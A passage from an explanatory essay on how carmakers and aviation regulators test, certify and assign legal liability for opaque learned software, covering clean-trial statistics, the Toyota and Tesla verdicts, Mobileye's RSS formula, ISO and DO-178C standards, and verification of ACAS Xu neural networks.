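N ≥ ln(1/κ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ (1/ε) × ln(1/κ)

To rule out a failure rate (ε) of 1 per cent with a 5 per cent risk (κ) of being misled by chance, the maker needs 299 clean trials. With ε and κ both at one in a million, it needs about 13.8 million, which take less than four hours on a computer at a millisecond each. Reducing κ adds relatively few trials because κ appears only inside a logarithm. Even if the maker accepted a 5 per cent risk instead of one in a million, it would still need 3 million trials. A tenfold reduction in ε, however, requires ten times as many trials.

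Prokhorov estimates that a misfire monitor must judge about a billion firings over a car's life. A failure rate just under one in a million would still allow up to 1,000 errors. Spread over the car's life, those errors would never turn on a warning light, but a controller would need a much stricter test if every failure were dangerous. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take 13.8 billion trials without a failure, or 160 days at a millisecond each.

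The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real driving. A V-12 at 3,000 revolutions a minute produces 13.8 million firings in under 13 hours, so one driver could collect them in two days, all from one engine in one spell of weather. They would be little evidence of how the network performs on a worn engine in winter. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure, which was Marko's difficulty with the 13 unexplained detections. The count, like a proof, holds for only one set of weights, which is another reason to freeze the network.

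Prokhorov complained that some managers insisted on testing a network with data as different as possible from its training data. He is right that nobody should expect a network to work far outside what it has learned, but the managers had a point, because owners will take their cars to places the engineers never tried. Engineers can switch the network off in unfamiliar conditions, as the Californian rule allows on rough roads, or pair it with a second, more transparent module, as Prokhorov suggested.

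### Readable code that nobody could follow

The formula works equally well for hand-written programs, and a lawsuit against Toyota showed why someone might need it for one. In 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was driving a Toyota Camry in Oklahoma when it sped through an intersection and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the plaintiffs argued Toyota had long known of problems in its electronic throttle system, and that Toyota had always denied there were any.

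The main evidence came from Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs. He concluded that the throttle code was of unreasonable quality and contained bugs, according to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*. In testimony quoted by Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a vehicle safety research firm, he said some parts were so complex that they were "unmaintainable", because fixing one fault would probably create another. He called the protections against failure a "house of cards". He also read out a 2007 document in which a Toyota programmer described the engine control program as "spaghetti-like".

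The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* covered product liability and deceit, and included a section for punitive damages. The jurors awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family, and decided that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*. Toyota settled within days. It had won three earlier jury trials over sudden acceleration, but none of those plaintiffs had alleged the software defect that Barr described, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

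The verdict does not settle whether software caused the crash. Barr, who was working for one side, testified that several problems could have caused it. In a statement published in Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he wrote that his team had found a malfunction that NASA engineers had looked for without success. This disagreement is evidence that the program was opaque. Toyota's programmers had written it without any machine learning, and any competent programmer could read a single line, but it was so large and tangled that two groups of experts came to different conclusions about what the whole program might do.

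Hand-written code gives a lawyer more specific things to attack than a neural network does. Barr could point to particular faults and quote a programmer's embarrassing remark. An expert examining the network in Ford's van would find 469 coefficients, none of which anyone could call a bug. That might protect a maker, though perhaps not by much. The expert could still attack the training drives, the choice of tests or the lack of an independent safeguard, and Barr was criticizing the safeguards when he made his "house of cards" remark. If evidence that software could have caused a crash is enough to persuade a jury, a maker gains less from nobody being able to say exactly how it failed.

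A mistake by Ford's network was also less dangerous, since it could turn on a warning light or cut off a cylinder, whereas a mistake by Toyota's throttle software could kill someone. Ford's experience therefore shows that a carmaker would accept an opaque model where an error meant a wasted trip to the garage. It is little evidence that carmakers would accept one in later functions such as driver assistance, where an error can cause a crash.

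## Automated driving: learned control, formal safety rules and jury verdicts

Carmakers now sell cars in which a single neural network does most of the driving, even though its mistakes can kill people. Their legal risk depends partly on who counts as the driver. SAE International, an engineering society, grades automation in levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the person at the wheel must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car prompts them. At Level 4 nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its permitted area.

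### Separate modules or a single network

Until a few years ago, most automated cars had a modular design. In this design, neural networks find vehicles, people and lane markings in the sensor data and list their positions and speeds. A planner, often hand-written, uses this list to choose a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. In an end-to-end design, one network takes in camera images and produces the path or the steering command. It learns everything in between from recordings of driving.

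Modular and end-to-end designs differ most in how engineers trace and fix a failure. Suppose a car fails to brake for a fire engine parked across its lane. In a modular car, an engineer can check the logged list of detected objects. If the list puts the fire engine in the next lane, the perception network was at fault. If the list is right, the engineer can look for the planning rule that ignored the fire engine. An end-to-end network has no such rule and need not produce a list. The engineer can retrain it on more recordings of parked fire engines, but this also changes the weights that handle roundabouts and cyclists, so the whole network needs testing again.

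The list is also the main weakness of the modular design, because the planner can use only what is on it. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, gave the example of a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to weigh one against the other for every size of puddle, whereas a network can learn the trade-off from human drivers. Elluswamy also said that engineers can get intermediate results from Tesla's network, such as a three-dimensional map of the surroundings, for debugging. These results have the same weakness as after-the-fact explanations, since the network could map a fire engine correctly and still base its steering on something else.

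Tesla adopted the end-to-end design early, with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026). Tesla wrote in its early 2024 release notes that the network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Wayve, a British developer, has favoured learned driving since it was founded in 2017. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, still argues for separate parts that engineers can check individually.

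Other firms combine the two. Mercedes built its newest system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, with the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's software uses an end-to-end network for ordinary driving and runs a conventional program beside it as a safeguard. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, trains its networks together, from sensor input to planned path. The networks also produce readable descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer in the car checks the path. Both arrangements fit the adaptation hypothesis, since the firms kept the opaque network and added parts that are easier to check.

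### Mobileye's formula for fault

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at Mobileye, proposed a mathematical definition of careful driving that could be checked. They objected to judging safety by miles driven. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that means one death in 30 billion miles. By Prokhorov's formula for trials without failures, ruling out that rate with a 5 per cent risk of being misled by chance would take about 90 billion miles, and the mileage count would start again after any change to the planning software.

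They doubted that simulation could replace those miles. A simulator that predicts accidents well for one version of the software may fail for the next, if the new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones. They also objected that systems developed purely from data are hard to explain: "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason".

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law that expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A driver must not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, must take care where the view is blocked, and must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. The aim is that the car never causes a crash. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway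 cannot stop the cars around it from swerving into it.

The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum gap. Let the rear car travel at speed v and the front car at speed u. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

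or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs 31.5² / 8 = 124.0 m to stop. The front car stops in 30² / 16 = 56.3 m. The safe distance is therefore 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 m.

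The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction, which carries safety forward from one moment to the next. It starts when the gap is safe. If the gap ever becomes shorter than d, the rear car has to respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, because the front car slows faster from the moment their speeds match. The formula ensures that some gap remains in both cases. A car that has stopped may not set off until the gap is safe, so the argument can begin again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion, and translated the model into Python code in a way that carried the proof over.

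An 83 m gap is 2.8 seconds at this speed, while many drivers learn to leave two, so other cars would keep moving into it. The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. It would fall to 21 m if the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² too, or rise to 139 m if instead the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these numbers, because they determine what a driver may assume about other people.

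Blame under RSS also depends on these assumptions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car, 83 m behind, brakes at only 4 m/s², they collide at about 34 km/h. Under RSS the rear car is not at fault, because it responded properly and the front car braked harder than the assumed maximum. Courts do not have to accept that. A jury might ask why a car that could have braked harder did not, and compliance with the formula would be only one piece of evidence about reasonable care.

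RSS also assumes that the car has accurate positions and speeds for everything around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle perception separately, using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each fails once in about 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the clean-trial formula, testing each system would take about 95,000 hours of recorded driving, close to their estimate of roughly 100,000. The saving in test hours disappears if the systems fail together, as a camera and a laser scanner might in thick fog.

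Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limits a car's actions regardless of how its software chooses them, so an engineer can apply it to a hand-written planner or an opaque neural network. In either case the engineer can verify that the car's actions stay within the RSS limits, but only to the extent that its perception is correct.

### Standards for broken parts and for bad decisions

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, covers a different kind of failure, in which a component breaks or the software has a bug. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D according to how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The grade determines how much evidence they need. They must trace each safety requirement to the software that meets it and the test that checks it. Such tracing is difficult for a learned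 model because nobody can point to the weights that detect a child beside a parked van.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered ISO 26262 necessary but not sufficient, because a car with faultless electronics can still make a dangerous driving decision. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately in some conditions, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles and does not require an interpretable model. A maker following it sets safety requirements for the learned part, checks that the data cover the conditions in which the car will drive, argues from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitors the model in use.

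ISO 26262 also gives makers a reason to combine neural networks with conventional software. They can split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, and if one part meets the full grade, the other need not meet any grade. A carmaker can therefore concentrate its evidence on a small conventional program that overrules the network. However, the program can brake only for what it detects, so it needs its own reliable way of detecting what is on the road.

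American carmakers do not need a regulator's approval before selling a new model, and these standards are voluntary. They matter in court as evidence of what careful firms do, but a jury may find a design unsafe even if it follows industry practice.

### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system that kept the car in its lane and at a set speed. McGee was on the phone when he dropped the handset and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

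According to Tesla's post-trial motion (2025), the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* alleged three design defects in Autopilot: it worked on roads it was not designed for, did too little to make drivers pay attention, and did not brake automatically for objects outside the car's lane. They also alleged a failure to warn. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla's instructions limited Autopilot to divided highways without crossing traffic, but the car did not enforce this limit. The car judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which owners could imitate with an orange or a water bottle. Drivers who ignored the warnings lost Autopilot, but could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee, the driver in the crash, had lost it 23 times in three months, including once on that trip.

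None of these theories required anyone to explain a neural network. Tesla could have used a map to limit Autopilot to certain roads and a timer to lock out inattentive drivers for longer. The braking theory was the most closely related to the network, but it too concerned what Tesla had designed the car to brake for. At 62 miles an hour, the RSS formula would have required braking about 121 m before the Tahoe, but only if the software had treated a vehicle parked off the road as an obstacle in its path. In *Bookout v. Toyota* the main evidence came from an expert's reading of the source code, whereas this case was mostly about how Tesla let people use its system.

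Tesla's strongest defence was about causation. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted. General Motors' Super Cruise already had some of them, since it worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

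In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee, who had already settled, and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides's family at about $59 million, making Tesla's shares $23.1 million and $19.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

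Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted the arguments about road limits and driver attention. That seems right, though the award does not show how much each argument counted. Tesla's marketing probably affected the size of the award more than those arguments did, because punitive damages, which depend on how badly a company behaved, made up more than four-fifths of the total. The jury heard about Elon Musk's claims for the technology, and the judge's pretrial opinion had cited a 2016 promotional video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Tesla complained that the evidence about Musk, other accidents and its handling of the crash data had prejudiced the jury.

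Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's challenge to the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. If that court accepts Tesla's reading of Florida law, which would cap punitive damages at three times the company's share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has urged the court to reject any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishment makes no sense when the jury blamed mainly the driver.

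Tesla predicted that the verdict would lead carmakers to abandon safety features, but there is little sign of that so far. S&P Global Mobility reported in April 2026 that Ford, General Motors and Rivian were offering hands-free Level 2 systems on more models.

Tesla's move to a single network began more than a year before the verdict, so the verdict did not cause it. Tesla had also tightened its checks on drivers before the trial, through a December 2023 recall of about two million cars that followed a federal investigation. The clearest change since the verdict has been to the Autopilot name. Electrek (2026) reports that in January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which steered customers towards FSD at $99 a month. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* attributes the change at least partly to California's motor vehicle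 department, which had threatened to suspend Tesla's dealer licence over misleading marketing.

Tesla's results in other cases have been mixed. In 2023 a jury cleared the company over an earlier fatal crash after it argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence Autopilot was on (Fortune, 2023). Since the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla has tended to settle. One confidential settlement concerned a driver who died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California (凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The judge in that case had allowed the family to argue that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

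These suits give carmakers good reason to monitor drivers, limit where a system works and describe it accurately, but much less reason to replace an opaque network with an interpretable one. The version of Autopilot at issue in *Benavides* was in fact the older, modular kind, with learned perception and largely hand-written planning.

### Who answers for a car that drives itself

Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, went on sale in Germany in 2022 and reached the United States a year later. Unlike Tesla, Mercedes accepted legal responsibility for the driving while the system was in control, but this covered very little driving. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in Nevada and California, at up to 40 miles an hour, in daylight and good weather, and cost $2,500 a year, according to InsideEVs. The German version later worked at up to 95 km/h, but heise's *Mercedes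 S-Class Facelift* reports that too few customers found it attractive.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in early 2026 and turned to MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system under which the driver always remains responsible. The system can drive in cities under supervision, and DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that Mercedes plans to allow hands-free driving at up to 85 miles an hour on approved American highways from spring 2027. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* relays an interview in which the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that a firm can enter a market too early. Mercedes now plans to skip to Level 4, but not before 2030. BMW has also moved from a Level 3 system to a supervised one that costs far less.

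Neither company has blamed liability. Mercedes cited American regulation and the value to customers, and WardsAuto notes that a Level 3 system needs certification state by state. But a firm that is liable for every mistake has reason to confine its system to conditions it is almost sure the system can handle, and a system that works only in daytime traffic jams is hard to sell. Mercedes could offer a large learned network on city streets by handing responsibility back to the driver. The technology also improved, so the change in liability was not the only cause.

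Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a car drives before the car can legally drive itself. While the car is in control, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding, but must still respond to a request to take over. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The standard is based on performance, so an opaque network could meet it. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which would have been relevant to Autopilot. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in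 the second half of 2027.

Because Waymo's cars have no driver, claims go to the company. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its record with that of human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix (Waymo, 2023) and used a baseline of over 600,000 claims from 125 billion miles of human driving. According to Insurance Journal's *New Study Says Autonomous Vehicles Significantly Reduce BI/PD Claims* (2023), Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

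Waymo had no injury claims over 3.8 million miles, but by the clean-trial formula this rules out only a true rate above about 0.8 claims per million miles. Swiss Re's figure for human drivers was 1.1, so Waymo was very probably safer, but by an uncertain margin. A second study, covering about 25 million miles, is stronger evidence. Waymo (2024) reports 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims, even compared with human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021, many of which had automatic emergency braking.

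Waymo helped to produce both studies, but it could not easily have improved its results by leaving out minor collisions, because the people its cars hit decide whether to claim. An insurer can use such figures to price the risk without understanding any of Waymo's networks. However, the figures are weak evidence about fatal crashes. If human drivers cause about one fatal accident in 30 million miles, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed, even an ordinary driver would have about a 43 per cent chance of covering 25 million miles without one.

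## Aircraft software: tables, networks and exact diagrams competing for certification

Aircraft makers, unlike American carmakers, need approval before they sell a new model, and their software standard assumes that people wrote the code from a specification. Learned models fit that standard badly. The most closely studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its lookup tables are too large for current aircraft computers, and neural networks could replace them using about one two-thousandth of the space. Researchers have asked for years whether anyone could certify the networks.

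### Requirements, code and tests

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C. An international committee wrote it, and both the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, and EASA accept it as the way to show that such software is fit to fly. Engineers first give each function a design assurance level, based on the worst that could happen if it failed. The level sets how many objectives they must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

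| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, with proof that it matters on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Under DO-178C, every piece of code must implement a written requirement. Engineers derive the software requirements from the aircraft's requirements and refine them until a programmer can write code from them. They record each link so that an inspector can trace any line of code back to its requirement. They also write their tests from the requirements.

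A requirement might read, "The horn shall sound when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up." At level C, one test with the aircraft low and the gear up may run every statement. Level B adds a test in which the horn stays silent. Level A requires three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Together, they show that height and gear position each change the result.

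Measuring coverage can reveal behaviour that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer left in a line that silences the horn during maintenance checks. No requirement mentions it, so no test reaches it, and the coverage report shows that the line never ran. The engineers must then delete the line, justify it or write the missing requirement.

Neither the tracing nor the coverage works for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network can have requirements, such as a maximum error rate, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Nearly every input uses the whole network, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. If the network has learned the equivalent of the maintenance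 line, the coverage report will not show it.

Code coverage is a poor test of a lookup table, as it is of a neural network, because reading one entry runs all of the table's code. But an inspector can compare each entry with the value engineers specified, which isn't possible for a network's weights because no one specifies their values.

### What regulators will accept so far

EASA's guidance for machine learning is a 2024 concept paper, which the agency described as neither definitive nor detailed. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, so the weights are frozen before the aircraft flies. It will not accept a learned component at level A or B. An applicant also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is part of a larger system. Carmakers have more freedom, since ISO 26262 lets them meet the full evidence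 requirement with an independent conventional part.

EASA asks for "learning assurance" instead of links from requirement to code. The applicant must document where the data came from, show that they cover the system's operating conditions, test on separate data, and estimate how much worse the model could do on new inputs. Engineers need enough explanation to investigate a fault, and pilots need enough to use the output sensibly. Where nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects extra safety measures, so opacity alone does not rule out a network at the lower levels.

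The concept paper also contains slight evidence for the avoidance hypothesis. Most applications EASA received relied on learning, but the agency observed that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods, in which people write down the rules or facts that the system uses. It didn't say how many applicants, or for which functions.

The FAA has worked from individual projects rather than writing general rules first. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which does not change in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The first approvals will cover only learned AI, which stays fixed, like the networks in engine control and medical imaging. Under the roadmap, applicants should begin with minor functions and use existing procedures wherever these still work.

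The two authorities disagree about what counts as good evidence. EASA emphasizes how the developers worked. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that this emphasis neglects the finished model, and wants measurements of the model's expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, how it behaves outside its intended conditions, and whether its data cover all valid inputs. The FAA's approach is closer to the performance hypothesis, though the agency also expects applicants to keep decisions traceable to requirements.

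A joint standard could bring them together, but it is late. A committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International has been working since 2019 on what Europe will call ED-324 and the United States ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was put out for comment on 1 August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a publication target of June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

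European rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed regulation on trustworthy AI, which sets general requirements for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* in September that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

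In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of its concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be far away or absent. Like the previous edition, the draft is guidance and creates no legal duty.

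### A small network to test the path

Collins Aerospace chose a low-risk function, Recommended Cruise Level, for its first network. The function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore it. Conventional software could already calculate this altitude, but a compact network gives much the same advice with less computing. A bad suggestion wastes some fuel, so the function is at level D.

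At a business aviation conference, Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said that the function was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year, describing the network, the conditions it was meant for, how the company had gathered the data and trained on them, and how the finished network had performed. They then agreed on a method of showing compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, the document it uses for novel questions that its rules do not answer. Collins still had to provide all the evidence normally required at the network's level.

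An approved issue paper records an agreement about what evidence will suffice. It does not approve a product for sale, and neither Evans nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has approved an altitude adviser containing the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025, but when EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed rules, guidance and research projects and no approved network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American government report from June, still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Either authority may have approved a network without publicising it, but the Collins agreement is the closest to an approval on the public record.

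Other firms also decide function by function where to use networks. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, said on the same panel that its autonomy software uses machine learning for only three functions (navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness) and classical methods for the rest. He attributed the choice to performance, since networks are better at recognising what a camera sees. He also wanted a way to improve a frozen model periodically without repeating the whole certification, similar to the change control plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices.

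### Five tables too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to succeed TCAS II, the collision alarm on today's airliners. It covers vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, but research on compressing it has focused on the horizontal part, which gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

The designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for when to turn. In this kind of mathematical model, each action leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. The designers gave a near collision a very high penalty and an unnecessary alert a low one, and a computer calculated the expected penalty of every advisory in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

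A situation has six measurements: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, the distance to the intruder, the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. Rounded to a grid, they allow

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states.

There are five such tables, one for each advisory the system might have given last. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) puts each table at 944 MB, or about ten bytes per state, enough for five two-byte scores. Together the tables take 4.7 GB, about nine times the memory of the latest version of one widely used flight management computer, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives as 512 MB.

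Tables have a great advantage in certification because the table is itself the specification, so a program that returns the right entry meets its requirement by definition. A smaller replacement therefore has an unusually clear test to pass, which is to give the same advisory as the table in every state. Most learned models have no such complete reference to be checked against. For a pedestrian detector, for example, it would have to list everything a pedestrian can look like, and nobody has such a list.

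### Forty-five networks

Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the tables with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to lost separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five measurements and estimates the five scores. It has six layers of 50 units, with 13,305 weights and constants that take 53 kB at four bytes each. All 45 networks take 2.4 MB.

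Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks, the first for each table, with the tables themselves. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it calls for a turn.

This weakness is hard to see in an overall average, because most states need no action. The first network agreed with the table in 97.76 per cent of these "clear" states but only 57.44 per cent of the others. If nine states in ten were clear, overall agreement would be 93.7 per cent, which could make the network look like a good copy.

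It is harder to say how dangerous the mismatches are, because Boniol and colleagues counted a weak left in place of a strong left as heavily as "clear of conflict" in place of a turn, and they tested only five of the 45 networks. Near the boundary between two advisories, their scores may be almost equal, so choosing the wrong one may do little harm. A regulator applying DO-178C would still have to treat each mismatch as a failed requirement.

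### Proofs about one decision at a time

Agreement at the grid points also does not establish what a network does between them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver called Reluplex to answer such questions exactly and tested it on these networks.

The table saw's toy network shows the method. Taking the worst case for each unit separately proved that its braking signal y was at least 1.2 for any hand at closeness 0.8 or more, although the true minimum was 2.2. An exact method works by cases. A unit that computes max(0, z) is either on, and passes z along, or off, and passes along zero. Once it is settled which units are on, the whole network is one linear formula. For these hands both units are always on, so

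y = (2c − s) + 2(c + s − 0.5) = 4c + s − 1

This is smallest when c = 0.8 and s = 0, and the result is 2.2.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, each either on or off, so the number of possible cases has 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts without deciding which units are on, solves the linear part of the problem with a version of the simplex algorithm, and then repairs any unit whose output does not fit its input under the ReLU function. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. It ends with either an input that violates the property or a proof that no such input exists. The running time still grows exponentially with network size, which limits the method to small networks.

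Katz and colleagues specified ten properties that a collision-avoidance system should have. One is that it should not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. They used Reluplex to prove this for nearly all of the 45 networks, over every input in the range and not just the grid points.

But each property concerns a single decision, and avoiding a collision takes a series of them. The system gives a new advisory about once a second, and the aircraft's new position becomes the next input. A network that alternates between left and right turns, each defensible on its own, could keep the aircraft on nearly the same course until it collides. To rule this out, a proof has to follow the aircraft and the network together over time, as a closed loop.

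In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) divided the possible encounters into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any encounter that began at a safe distance could end in one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that turned at once when told to, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Although these assumptions favoured the neural networks, they still found encounters in which an aircraft following the networks' advice collided.

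This is strong evidence against these particular networks, because the collisions occur with the networks as published and anyone can replay them. It is not evidence about the tables, which Bak and Tran were not testing. Nor does it rule out the method, since Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have proved closed-loop safety for the networks in a pair of simplified, open-source systems modelled on the ACAS X family. The episode is still a problem for a certifier, because the networks had passed a set of exact and correct proofs, but the properties proved were not enough to prevent a collision.

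### A network with a list of its mistakes

Because the correct advisory is known for every state in the grid, an engineer can run a network on all of them and store the correct advisories for the states it gets wrong in a small table. In flight, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if the state is not there. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, call this a safety net. Boniol and colleagues measured 1.6 microseconds for one run of a network on a desktop computer. At that speed, checking all 449 million states of ACAS Xu would take about 12 minutes.

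Christensen and colleagues worked with the two simplified systems, HCAS for horizontal and VCAS for vertical manoeuvres, rather than ACAS Xu itself. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which leaves 2.2 million states spread over 40 networks. VCAS has 36 million states and nine networks.

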